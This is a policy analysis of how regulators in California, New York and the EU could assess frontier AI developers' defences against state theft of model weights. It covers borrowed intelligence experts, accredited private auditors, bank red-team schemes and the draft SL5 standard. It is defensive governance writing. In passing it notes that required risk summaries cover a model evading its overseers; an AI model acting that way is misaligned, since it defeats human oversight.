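California has the opposite problem. The United States has an intelligence community, but the state has little claim on its experts' time. Under the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, developers report serious safety incidents through a portal run by the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. State law counts the federal Department of Homeland Security and the FBI among the center's member organisations. This gives the state a channel to both agencies, but their membership does not mean that they lend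 it experts.

Federal help to the states is also shrinking. The federal government stopped funding a network that gave states free monitoring and threat intelligence in late 2025, and the administration has proposed cutting CISA's budget by about $707 million, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new AI cyber defense program* (2026). Newsom, a political opponent of the president, has reason to stress the cuts. But California is now paying for its public bodies to belong to that network, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* shows. The governor's new programme will use AI to defend state systems and critical infrastructure, but does not involve inspecting AI developers.

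### Secret findings in an enforcement case

An expert on loan from the NSA might rely on a classified report about a Chinese operation to conclude that a developer is vulnerable. If the regulator then fined the developer and the developer appealed, its lawyers could ask to see the classified evidence.

American courts sometimes let the government rely on secret evidence, within limits. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged President Obama's order to sell its wind farms near a Navy site. A federal appeals court held that the company had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence, but not the classified evidence. In *Al Haramain v. Treasury* (2011), another appeals court faulted the Treasury, which had frozen a charity's assets, for not offering something like an unclassified summary or access for a lawyer with a clearance. Both cases involved federal decisions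 about national security. A state attorney general seeking a fine would be in a much weaker position, because the federal government controls the secrets and can refuse to release them.

European judges are stricter. In *Kadi*, a 2013 case about a Saudi businessman whom the EU had sanctioned over terrorism, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the authorities must be able to support their reasons with evidence. Judges may examine material that the other side cannot see, but they must disregard anything the authorities withhold from the court. They would probably overturn a Commission fine that rested only on an intelligence agency's word.

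A regulator can often avoid relying on secret intelligence in court by using it to decide where to look, then collecting ordinary evidence there. For example, the agency expert recommends testing a particular route into the developer's network. If the testers reach a copy of the model's weights, the regulator can show a judge the test report and leave the intelligence out. This works for faults anyone can recognise once they know where to look, such as an unpatched server or a forgotten password file. It fails when a weakness matters only because some state has a secret tool to exploit it, which is when the regulator most needs the expert.

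### Verdicts that colleagues cannot check

Even without a court case, a regulator may struggle to use a borrowed expert's conclusions. If the expert says that a design would not stop a top intelligence service, the expert can't tell uncleared colleagues why. Those colleagues therefore can't judge whether the expert's conclusions are sound, overcautious or too lenient. A regulator could get clearances for a few permanent staff, or borrow two experts from different agencies and compare their conclusions, though that would require twice as many experts.

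The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard for the new model tests and applies it, with no outside validation. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres work mainly for government, have secure facilities, and do not depend on developers for money because their outside work is limited. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The same arrangement could work for testing developers' defences. Its main weakness is that the centres are less independent of the Pentagon than of the developers, because they have long worked for the agencies whose judgment they would check.

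Borrowed staff also return to their agencies. If an expert needs six months to learn how a developer's systems work and leaves after two years, a quarter of the loan is spent learning. A regulator that wants three fully useful experts at any time would therefore need four on loan.

After the loan, the expert returns to an agency with its own interest in the developer. DiMolfetta relays reporting that the NSA has been using versions of Mythos experimentally, partly to see how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. An officer who expects to rejoin that work might hesitate to anger an important supplier, or might carry back details that the developer disclosed only for the assessment. The borrower could write confidentiality terms into the loan and bar the officer from related work for a year or two afterward, but the NSA would then have less reason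 to lend its best people.

An agency may not have many experts to spare. Lending does not create new ones, and an agency that has lost staff will probably put its own missions first. Still, lending would take fewer people than staffing several red teams to run the agency's own tests. A handful of people on loan could choose the attack routes, question the developers' engineers and judge whether the testers had tried hard enough, though someone else would have to carry out the attacks.

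## The case for accredited private assessors

Private security firms could carry out those attacks, and perhaps also give the verdict. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a detailed case for this. It proposes a profession of private auditors, some commercial and some non-profit, who would see a developer's confidential records and systems, check its claims about safety and security, and publish conclusions that outsiders could rely on.

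A developer can't describe its defences in detail without helping attackers, and most readers couldn't judge the description. Unless an independent expert inspects the defences, the public has to take the developer's word for them. Brundage and colleagues compare this to companies "grading their own homework", which has a poor record in other industries. Companies already show their secrets to financial auditors, penetration testers and would-be buyers under strict terms, so a developer could do the same for a security auditor. Giving an auditor that access would also address Anthropic's objection to RAND's reported assessment.

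With private auditors, governments would not have to supply all the expertise. Private firms can pay more than public agencies, and a large pool of firms could try different methods, so the problems one firm overlooks would do less damage.

The auditors would examine the whole company. A developer might protect its public product well, with logins, usage limits and monitoring, but leave the servers that store its weights much more exposed. An audit of the product alone would be misleadingly favourable. Developers also keep many versions of a model, including research copies and custom versions in customers' data centres, and a thief may need only the least protected one.

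### What each level of assurance says about theft

Brundage and colleagues grade audits from AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) to AAL-4, based on how much confidence each audit justifies. They say their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can conclude about theft of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | One AI system, a few internal papers, written statements from the company | Very little, because the auditor takes most statements about security on trust |
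| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Logs, incident records, security documents, staff from several departments | The sampled controls work as described, with no basic failures |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision | The company follows its security rules throughout and is probably not hiding a serious gap |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of that, plus tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections and hardware samples to take apart | The company is not deceiving the auditor, even if it has tried hard to |

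In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if heavy investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

These levels mainly measure how hard it would be for a developer to deceive its auditor, while RAND's measure how hard it would be for an attacker to steal from the developer. An AAL-3 auditor with full access to an honest company might confirm that every control works as described, and a foreign intelligence service could still get in through a flaw unknown to both. Brundage and colleagues say an AAL-3 audit could miss unknown problems in open-source code and would not detect tampering in the hardware supply chain, either of which a top intelligence service may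 use. Although they argue for private auditors, they think AAL-4 probably requires government involvement, partly to give auditors access to national security information, and that some auditors may need security clearances.

Audit budgets are also probably too small to pay for a long imitation of a state campaign. An AAL-2 audit costs about as much as an OC3 attack on RAND's scale, and the money also has to cover tests of the developer's models and management. Even several million dollars a year is less than the $10 million that RAND allows for a single OC4 operation. The developer's cooperation makes up for only some of the difference.

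### Who does the work now

Developers currently hire outside assessors under individual contracts with strict confidentiality, and sometimes the public doesn't learn who the assessor was. It is therefore hard to compile a reliable list of the firms that test developers' defences, or to tell how good they are. Irregular is one of the more visible security firms in the field, and its chief technology officer contributed to a draft standard for SL5. Hacktron, the small firm that broke into OpenAI, has shown a different kind of skill. METR and Apollo Research, whose staff helped to write *Frontier AI Auditing*, are known mainly for evaluating models.

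The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard, AEF-1, that asks for disclosure of who did an assessment, what access they had, their conflicts of interest and what limits the developer put on publication. This helps readers interpret a result, but it doesn't establish that the assessor was competent.

Brundage and colleagues want a new accreditation programme for auditors, with a basic tier and specialist endorsements. They also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created to oversee companies' financial auditors after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. A government would approve the new body's standards, and the body could inspect audits, fine auditors and withdraw their accreditation. It could also pay its staff more than a government agency could.

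The body would need a law to back it, and passing one could take years. Until then, the proposal relies on pressure from customers, investors and insurers, and on governments refusing to buy AI for uses such as health and defence unless someone has audited it. A developer that picks and pays its own auditor may pick a lenient one, so the proposal also restricts auditors' ties to their clients.

Lawsuits are another problem. An auditor is usually a much smaller business than the developer it examines. If a harsh verdict hurts sales, the developer could bring a claim the auditor can't afford to fight. Auditors might then turn down the riskiest developers, which most need examining. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice, as long as it doesn't leave victims with nobody to sue.

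### A 2024 plan for dividing the work

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examined which AI audits a state should do itself. It compared nine auditing regimes, mostly American, in industries including aviation, accounting and nuclear power. Public bodies did more of the auditing where the risks to outsiders were large and uncertain, where checking a company's claims was expensive, and where the auditor would see sensitive information. They also did more in industries with only a few large companies, because there were fewer audits to do.

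Stein and colleagues concluded that public bodies should be directly involved in the most sensitive tests of AI models. They would leave most security audits to accredited private firms under public oversight, because such audits were well established in other industries. They made an exception for "certain kinds of security audits" that could expose information harmful to the public.

Their own criteria suggest that tests against state attackers belong in that exception, because the findings would help spies, the testing is expensive, and there are only a few frontier developers. The closest match among the nine regimes is cybersecurity at American nuclear plants, where public officials and plant staff collect the evidence together and the officials judge it. About 40 public employees do that work. For AI, Stein and colleagues roughly estimated that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds,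 though that estimate covered model testing as well as security.

The paper is also inconsistent about how standardised security audits are. It calls them relatively standardised when it assigns them to private firms, but elsewhere lists them among audits whose methods are unstandardised and require significant expertise. Both descriptions can be true, because checking that controls exist is much more standardised than judging whether they would stop a state attacker.

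In several of the industries that Stein and colleagues studied, including aviation and nuclear power, public bodies used what they learned from years of direct access to companies to write clearer guidelines, then gradually let private auditors take over some of the work. If AI followed that path, government red teams would test the first few developers and record what they learned, and private firms would later take over the parts that had become routine. This evidence is limited, because Stein and colleagues recorded who did the auditing but did not measure how well it worked.

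### How testers qualify to attack banks

Banks already face tests that imitate real attackers, and their regulators have had to decide which private firms are good enough to run them. Britain's scheme, CBEST, began in 2014. The regulator asks a bank to take a test, and the bank hires two accredited services. A threat-intelligence firm, which tracks hacking groups and sells what it learns, works out who might attack the bank and how. Penetration testers then try those attacks on the bank's live systems, and only a few senior staff know about the test.

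The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* allows about ten weeks for intelligence work and 14 weeks for the attacks, and says a whole project usually takes nine to 12 months. CISA's red team spent about five months inside a federal agency before telling the defenders, so an accredited private test is reasonably close to that in length.

The Bank of England accredits the firms. They must also belong to CREST, a membership body for security companies that sets exams and enforces a code of conduct. Each firm needs staff who have passed CREST exams in managing threat intelligence, managing a simulated attack and carrying one out. Those people sign off the main stages of the test. CREST is still revising its requirements for companies. In March 2026 it opened applications for new accreditations in threat intelligence and in testing that draws on it (CREST, 2026).

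According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the testers attack the bank's systems, and the regulator uses their reports to form its own view of the bank. The testers must tell the regulator if they suspect the bank of warning its defenders or keeping a weak system out of the test, and the bank must report any suspicion that the testing firm is using underqualified staff. An AI regulator could copy these rules without employing hackers, although it would need specialists who could understand the reports.

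The European Central Bank's TIBER-EU framework relies more on experience. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Guidance for Service Provider Procurement* (2025) requires a testing firm to provide references from at least five earlier assignments and a team of at least three people. The team's manager needs five years' experience and the other members need two. Between them, they must have taken part in at least five earlier tests. They should hold recognised certificates, but the ECB sets no exam of its own. An official called the test manager can stop the bank from signing a contract with an unsuitable firm, and can agree to exceptions if the bank takes other precautions. The guidance strongly recommends using a different firm for each test, because newcomers bring fresh methods. Significant banks in the EU must take such a test at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU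 SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025).

| Scheme | What the examiner looks at | Who examines | When | Does it test skill at imitating a state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBEST | The firm, and whether its staff hold CREST certificates | Bank of England | Before the firm takes CBEST work | Only through CREST's exams |
| CREST certificates | The individual's knowledge and skill | CREST, by exam | Before the person leads or signs off CBEST work | Partly; the exams cover simulated attacks in general |
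| TIBER-EU | Past work, CVs, certificates from elsewhere | The bank, with a veto for the test manager | Each time a bank hires a team | No; references take the place of an exam |
| Proposed programme for AI auditors | Individuals first, then firms, based on their staff and quality controls | A new accreditation body | Undecided | No; the suggested specialisms include cybersecurity but not state tradecraft |

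These schemes produce teams that can break into banks. Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* quotes a comment citing 469 successful tactics across 13 CBEST tests, about 36 per test. The same comment describes the tests as "limited point in time assessments", since a bank's systems start to change as soon as the testers leave. The count also leaves out attacks the testers never thought of, which matter most when the attacker is a state. Success against a bank also doesn't show how a team would do against a developer that had reached SL4.

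### An exam for SL4 and SL5 work

References from past clients can't show how many routes into their systems a team missed, because the clients don't know. A better exam would use mock AI data centres, in each of which the examiners had hidden a route that a state service might take. The share of routes a team found would estimate *d*, its chance of finding the way into a weak developer, at least for routes of that kind.

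Suppose the two teams from the earlier calculation, with *d* values of 60% and 95%, take the exam. If a team must break into all of five mock data centres, the weaker team passes about 8% of the time (0.6⁵) and the stronger team about 77% (0.95⁵), so the exam would reject nearly a quarter of excellent teams. With 20 data centres and a pass mark of 17, the weaker team passes less than 2% of the time and the stronger team about 98%. These figures assume that success in one data centre doesn't affect a team's chances in the next.

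The longer exam is much more reliable, but 20 exercises of 14 weeks each would take more than five years. So examiners would have to use short exercises that each cover one stage of an attack, such as getting from an office computer to the servers that hold the weights. A team could do well on these and still lack the patience and discipline for a long campaign. The exam would also have to test whether candidates understand AI systems, perhaps by asking them to distinguish a training run's normal traffic from the traffic of a theft.

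Only people who know state tradecraft can decide which attack routes to plant in the exam. The natural examiner is a national cyber agency, and the NSA already certifies the US military's red teams. This would use scarce experts efficiently, because a small group could write one exam for many firms instead of joining every test. But the agency would be reluctant to reveal its best methods here too, so the exam would probably lag behind the top services' methods and need frequent updates.

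An oversight body could also check finished work by having a second team repeat an assessment with the same access, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for audits in general. Suppose the first team finds 12 weaknesses and the second finds ten, six of which are the same. The second team has found half of what the first team found, so its ten are probably about half of all the weaknesses, which would put the total at about 20. Together the teams have found 16, so about four remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The method works only if the teams search independently. Two teams that learned from the same courses will tend to miss the same things, and the estimate will then be too low. Comparing their reports also won't reveal how a particular intelligence service gets in if neither team knows.

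### The draft SL5 standard as a yardstick

An assessor also needs a standard to assess against. Existing rules generally require developers to have safety and security policies, as Brundage and colleagues note, but do little to define how good the policies must be. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) offer a first draft of a standard for SL5, the highest security level. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* reports that current best practice at frontier AI organisations falls short of SL5.

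Under the draft, a developer would train and use its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. Any system that handles the weights directly would sit in a "weight enclave", a more isolated part of that network inside a single facility. Only tested and digitally signed code could run there, and hardware would limit how fast data could leave. Staff could enter the secure areas only with two specially vetted people present.

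An ordinary assessor could check a lot of this. For example, a laboratory can measure whether the racks in an enclave weaken radio signals by the required 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, across a wide range of frequencies. Links between sites need two encryption devices from different manufacturers, which anyone can confirm by looking at the devices and their certificates.

The limit on outgoing data suits private testers particularly well. It is meant to protect the weights even if every other defence has failed, so testers don't need a secret flaw to break in before they can examine it. The developer can give them control of a machine inside the enclave, as though a state had already broken in, and see how much data they can get out. The Bank of England has found similar tests valuable at banks, because defences are often weaker inside a network than at its edge. Starting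 inside lets a private firm examine many of the layers that SL4 and SL5 depend on without needing a state's skill at breaking through the first.

But the draft doesn't give a figure for the limit. An OC5 operation can last for years. Making the theft of a two-terabyte model take ten years would require a limit of about six kilobytes a second, far below the one megabyte a second in the earlier example. An assessor would have to judge whether the developer's limit was low enough, given how soon the model would be out of date and how likely the defenders were to notice the leak.

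Other parts of the draft would be even harder to certify. Thiergart and colleagues say that the best available screening for poisoned training data is insufficient against sophisticated attackers. They also doubt whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. An assessor could confirm that the company had interviewed an employee's referees, but could not rule out that a foreign intelligence service had recruited the employee. The draft covers only training and internal use, so a copy of the model that served customers over the internet would need a separate standard.

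The draft's physical requirements come from US intelligence rules for rooms that hold highly classified material. The biggest gap is that the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager decides whether a site meets them. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to end this kind of self-grading.

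The draft builds on a US government catalogue of security controls but omits the catalogue's section on assessment. It requires tests of whether data can escape, though the developer chooses how often to run them. Later versions may fill these gaps, since this one covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Training outside assessors who could judge an SL5 site would probably take years too.

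## The case for regulators' own staff, and what California and New York have

A regulator could also employ its own assessors. They would have no client to please, because a developer can't replace its regulator with a more lenient one after a harsh verdict. A law can let them demand documents, question employees and fine a company that refuses, while a private auditor sees only what a contract allows. Unlike an expert on loan from a spy agency, they would also stay in the job after the assessment, so they could check a year later whether a developer had kept its promises.

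Regulators' own staff would also answer to the public. Legislators can summon officials to explain why they passed a developer if a foreign service later steals its model, and a developer can appeal an unfair penalty in court. Both checks work badly when the verdict is classified or comes from a consultant under a confidentiality agreement.

Even a regulator that pays others to test needs some experts on staff. Britain's nuclear regulator expects power companies to be "intelligent customers", with enough knowledge to specify a contractor's work and judge the result. An AI regulator without that knowledge couldn't tell whether a red team had tried hard or had spent its time on the easiest systems. Two or three good people might be enough for this.

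The weakness of the case is that an official can have the legal right to enter every room in a data centre and still not know what to look for. California and New York have laws on frontier developers and are hiring people to administer them, so they are a good test of what in-house staff can judge.

### What the two laws require on security

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York amended its law in March to align it with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Both laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which have annual revenues above $500 million.

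New York's RAISE Act requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon that kills more than 50 people. The Act's final text, New York Senate bill *S. 8828*, lists ten subjects that the framework must describe in detail, including "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against insiders and outsiders. California's law contains the same item.

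Neither law sets a minimum level of protection or specifies which attackers a developer's defences must stop. A developer whose defences would stop criminals but not a foreign intelligence service can comply by describing them accurately. It can also redact the published framework to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity or national security. If it does, it must give the reason as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years, but the redaction clause doesn't require it to send that text to the state.

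The rules on reporting incidents have a bigger gap, because developers must report the theft of model weights only if it results in death or injury. If a Chinese or Russian intelligence service copied a model and used it quietly, the developer would not have to tell California or New York. According to a late analysis by the California Legislature, amendments to the state's bill narrowed certain kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

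Large developers also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains how to submit one confidentially. These summaries cover what a model might do inside the company, such as evading its overseers, and developers don't have to discuss spies in them.

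The duties to publish and report give state staff no right to enter a developer's premises or attack its systems. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required outside audits, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. The attorneys general of both states can use their general powers to demand documents and testimony when they investigate a suspected violation. They could obtain a developer's internal security reports this way, but they couldn't use those powers to test its security.

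### Eleven posts in California

Under the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) takes incident reports, the attorney general enforces the law, and the Department of Technology advises legislators on keeping its scope up to date.

The governor's proposed 2026-27 budget included two positions and $618,000 a year for Cal OES. The money is for setting up one channel for incident reports and another for the confidential summaries, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The two employees would join about 1,900 others at an agency that mostly handles wildfires, earthquakes and similar emergencies.

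The Department of Justice, which the attorney general heads, was to get eight positions and $2.2 million, falling to $2.1 million in later years. The California Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026) shows that the final budget agreement in June kept the figures for both bodies. The agreement also gave the Department of Technology one information technology manager and $360,000 for temporary staff or consultants. In all, California has budgeted for 11 positions to carry out SB 53.

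Neither the budget papers nor the tasks they list for these posts require experience of security testing, let alone of foreign intelligence services. Cal OES has to run the reporting channels and send legislators its findings on incidents by 1 January 2027, then every year. Two people can do that if few reports arrive, which is likely because a theft counts as a reportable incident only if somebody gets hurt.

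Eight people at the Department of Justice could do a fair amount of enforcement. The same Senate agenda includes a request for two lawyers and a legal secretary to pursue illegal online gambling. The department expected that team, with outside consultants and expert witnesses, to handle one or two cases at a time, each lasting about three years. At that rate, eight people could handle roughly three to five cases at a time, perhaps one for each leading developer. A case about state attackers would depend heavily on expert witnesses.

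The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a bill that would require the department to develop internal AI expertise and designate a team for AI law and policy. Such a team would make the state better at questioning developers, but AI expertise is only part of what someone needs to judge their resistance to state attackers.

Cal OES can also turn to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which it oversees. The final budget provides $717,000 in the first year for a "playbook" to help AI and cybersecurity specialists share information about threats. The centre's analysts could tell a vague security framework from a specific one, but they would still be reading the developer's own account of its defences.

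### New York's new office

New York assigned the RAISE Act to its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The department's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) registers large developers and receives their reports. It opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

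A large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York only if it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the costs of administering the act. This is close to a licence, except that the developer doesn't have to show that it is secure. In the statement, a privately held developer must name everyone who has owned at least 5% of it in the past five years, which could help a counterintelligence officer identify an investor with ties to a foreign government. A publicly traded developer has to name only those who own half or more.

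The fees give New York an advantage over California, which pays for its posts from general state funds. Developers can't withhold the money after a bad report or take it to a more lenient office, so paying it gives them much less influence than a private auditor's client has. The fees could also spare DIGIT from competing for state budget money each year. But they cover the cost of administering the act, which does not call for security tests, so DIGIT would probably need a new legal duty before it could charge developers for a red team.

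DIGIT can also write rules, and Davis Wright Tremaine describe the department's authority to do so as broad. It might use a rule to require more detail about how developers protect weights. A rule giving it the right to inspect data centres would go much further, and a developer could argue in court that the legislature never authorised that.

The office's first full-time employee is a compliance lawyer. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that Marc Gilman, whom Governor Kathy Hochul named deputy director in September, was head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake and teaches compliance at Fordham's law school. Gilman is well prepared to set up filings and enforce deadlines. Others in the department can help with technical matters. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*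 (2026) reports that staff with cybersecurity and AI expertise were already working on the law, and that the state's homeland security division was involved.

The department's job listings indicate what else it wants. For Gilman's post, *Deputy Director, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety & Education (RAISE)* specified ten years' work experience, including three in technology roles, and three years managing people. In August the department advertised two posts below it, paying up to about $161,000. *Assistant Director for Policy, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety & Education (RAISE)* (2026) specifies ten years' experience, three of them involving AI. *Assistant Director for Operations, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety & Education (RAISE)* (2026) specifies three years in technology and a record of managing projects. For both assistant posts, a degree can replace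 some of the experience.

None of the three listings includes a background in security or intelligence among its qualifications. DIGIT could still recruit someone who has worked against state hackers for the group of "AI experts" that the policy director will manage. But the listed duties are mainly reviewing filings, dealing with other agencies and preparing annual reports, so such a person would have little opportunity to use that experience.

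New York's attorney general, Letitia James, is responsible for most enforcement of the RAISE Act and announced a unit for this work on 17 November. The AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit is meant to take action against developers that break the RAISE Act or similar laws, support the office's other investigators and suggest new policies. Its leader, Cristy Phillips, was a special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, and the unit was still hiring when James announced it. It can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

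The unit's best source on security may be developers' own employees. Spangler reports that James's office had recently publicised a portal where technology workers can report dangerous and possibly illegal AI development. An engineer who knows that a developer's published account of its defences is false could tell the state what to ask for, so investigators wouldn't have to find the weakness themselves.

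Political hostility makes help from Washington even less likely. President Trump's December 2025 order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Hochul has accused the president of abdicating responsibility for AI safety.

### Borrowing the bank examiners

New York's Department of Financial Services already employs people to inspect computer security. Its cybersecurity regulation, Part 500, has applied to banks, insurers and other licensed companies since 2017 and requires precautions such as multi-factor login and regular penetration tests. Its listing for an examiner, *Financial Services Specialist 2 (Cybersecurity), SG-23* (2026), describes on-site examinations and up to 40% travel. Candidates need seven years' experience setting up, managing or auditing security controls, though degrees count towards it. They should know the main security frameworks and hold or be working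 towards a professional certificate, such as Certified Information Systems Auditor.

A bank examiner could be very useful at a frontier developer, because bank examiners look for the kind of lapses in basic security that let CISA's red team into a federal agency. With an AI engineer to explain where copies of the weights go, a small team of examiners could probably check many of the ordinary controls that RAND lists for SL2 and SL3.

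They would be much less useful against a state. An examiner who knows that a bank must test its defences can confirm that it did, but may not know which attacks the testers should have tried. The department's enforcement record also involves a different kind of threat. Law360's *Money Services Co. Fined $250K For Cyber Lapses* reports that Order Express, a money services business in Chicago, agreed to pay $250,000 for violations uncovered after a ransomware attack in 2022. Ransomware gangs reveal their attacks to demand payment, but a spy who had copied model weights would try to leave no trace, so there might be no known incident to prompt an investigation.

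Examiners would also have no right to enter a developer's premises. They can inspect a bank because the department licenses and supervises it, but registration under the RAISE Act brings no such supervision of a developer. DIGIT could already ask examiners to read security frameworks and draft questions. It would need the developer's consent or a change in the law to send them into a data centre.

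The department has one other team that could help, its Cybersecurity Intelligence Unit, which analyses threats to financial companies and exchanges information with law enforcement and federal agencies. In August the department advertised for a deputy superintendent to lead the unit. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Deputy Superintendent for Cybersecurity Intelligence (Director Financial Services Programs 3, NS)* (2026) lists 14 years' experience in fields such as threat analysis and incident response as a qualification, again with credit for degrees. It doesn't list a clearance or work in an intelligence service. The unit could brief DIGIT on hacking groups that private firms and federal agencies have described. That would be a good start, but the unit serves the financial sector and has no formal role under the RAISE Act.

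### Which verdicts each state could reach

A state can decide some questions by reading a document, but it has to test a system to decide others. The table shows which questions the existing staff could decide without borrowing experts or hiring a testing firm.

| Verdict | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| A required framework or report is missing | Yes | Yes |
| A security statement contradicts the developer's own records | Yes, if the attorney general obtains the records | Yes, if the attorney general obtains the records |
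| The developer broke a specific promise in its framework | Often, with records or a whistleblower | Often, and bank examiners could help to read the evidence |
| Ordinary security controls work throughout the company | No; it has neither the access nor staff hired for the task | Bank examiners have most of the skills but no right to enter |
| The defences would stop an OC5 attacker | No | No |

Suppose a developer claims in its framework that its weights are safe from every foreign intelligence service, but its own red team had reached them a month earlier. Lawyers in either state could use the red team's report to show that the claim was misleading, without needing to know how the team got in.

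Without such a report, the state would have to prove that a capable intelligence service could succeed, and the developer would call an expert to deny it. RAND's interviewees disagreed about what the top attackers can do, so a judge would probably hear a credible witness on each side. Both laws also excuse statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. A developer that had hired a respected firm and passed its test would have a strong defence, even if the firm had missed the route a state attacker would use.

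Penalties for breaking a framework's promises can also encourage developers to make vague ones. A developer that promises to keep its weights on a network with no outside connection risks a fine if an engineer connects a laptop to it, while one that promises "industry-leading safeguards" risks much less. The duty to describe practices in detail discourages vagueness, but somebody has to decide how much detail is enough. DIGIT could write a rule listing what a developer must cover, such as where it keeps copies of the weights, who can reach them and which grade of attacker it is trying to stop. Existing staff could check the answers for completeness, and developers could redact sensitive answers from the published version.

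### Disclosure, not certification

Defenders of the two laws can fairly reply that neither requires the state to certify anyone's security. The laws make developers explain what they do and penalise them for lying about it. Customers, researchers and journalists can then draw their own conclusions. On this view, Cal OES doesn't need to employ former intelligence officers, just as a securities regulator doesn't need to know which companies will make a profit.

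The reply is right about what the laws promise, and disclosure can be useful even if the state employs no experts. Anybody can understand Anthropic's statement in August that some state attackers were outside the scope of its safeguards. A legal duty to describe security practices, with penalties for misleading statements, makes it riskier for a company to obscure such a limit with general assurances.

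But the comparison with securities is too generous, because investors can eventually compare a company's forecasts with its profits, whereas a theft of model weights may never be discovered. Outsiders also can't assess defences from a framework that leaves out the sensitive details. New York's public will learn little from incident reports, which are exempt from the state's freedom of information law. DIGIT's annual report, due from 2028, will give only anonymised and aggregated information about incidents. This much secrecy may be necessary to avoid helping thieves, but it leaves nobody outside the developer able to make the judgments that a disclosure law relies on the public to make.

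New York could move beyond disclosure more easily than California, because it already registers developers, charges them fees and employs security examiners. Hochul has said she will look for ways to build on the RAISE Act. The most useful addition would be to give DIGIT the right to inspect developers and commission tests at their expense. Its examiners could then check the ordinary controls themselves, and DIGIT could hire outside specialists to test resistance to attacks at OC4 and above.

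## What the European AI Office has

The European Union already collects details about developers' security that New York would need a new rule to get. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models that could cause large-scale harm to provide adequate cybersecurity for those models and for the sites and machines that hold them. A voluntary code sets out one way to comply, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed it. Its safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) and has each developer set a "Security Goal" specifying which attackers its defences should stop. The goal must cover outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders and "other expected threat actors". State attackers fit only the last category, so the developer is the first to decide whether to expect them.

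The European Commission's AI Office enforces these rules. If a developer left states out of its security goal, the office could challenge that using public information, because the NSA has said publicly that foreign services are targeting AI labs. Judging whether the defences are good enough is harder. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory sends the office a report describing its goal, its security measures and how they meet the goal, including how far they follow guidance such as RAND's. Competent security staff could check many of the measures in the Code, such as a register of every device that stores the weights. But the Code calls for outside security reviews only if the developer's own expertise is inadequate, and it lists no qualifications for the reviewers, although it suggests a doctorate or three years' relevant experience for people who test what a model can do.

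The office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), the office can demand documents, evaluate a model (with outside experts if necessary), and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. As Christoph describes them, these powers don't include a right to enter a data centre or attack a company's network, so an evaluation, like the American ones, would cover the model but not the defences around it.

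### Counting the staff

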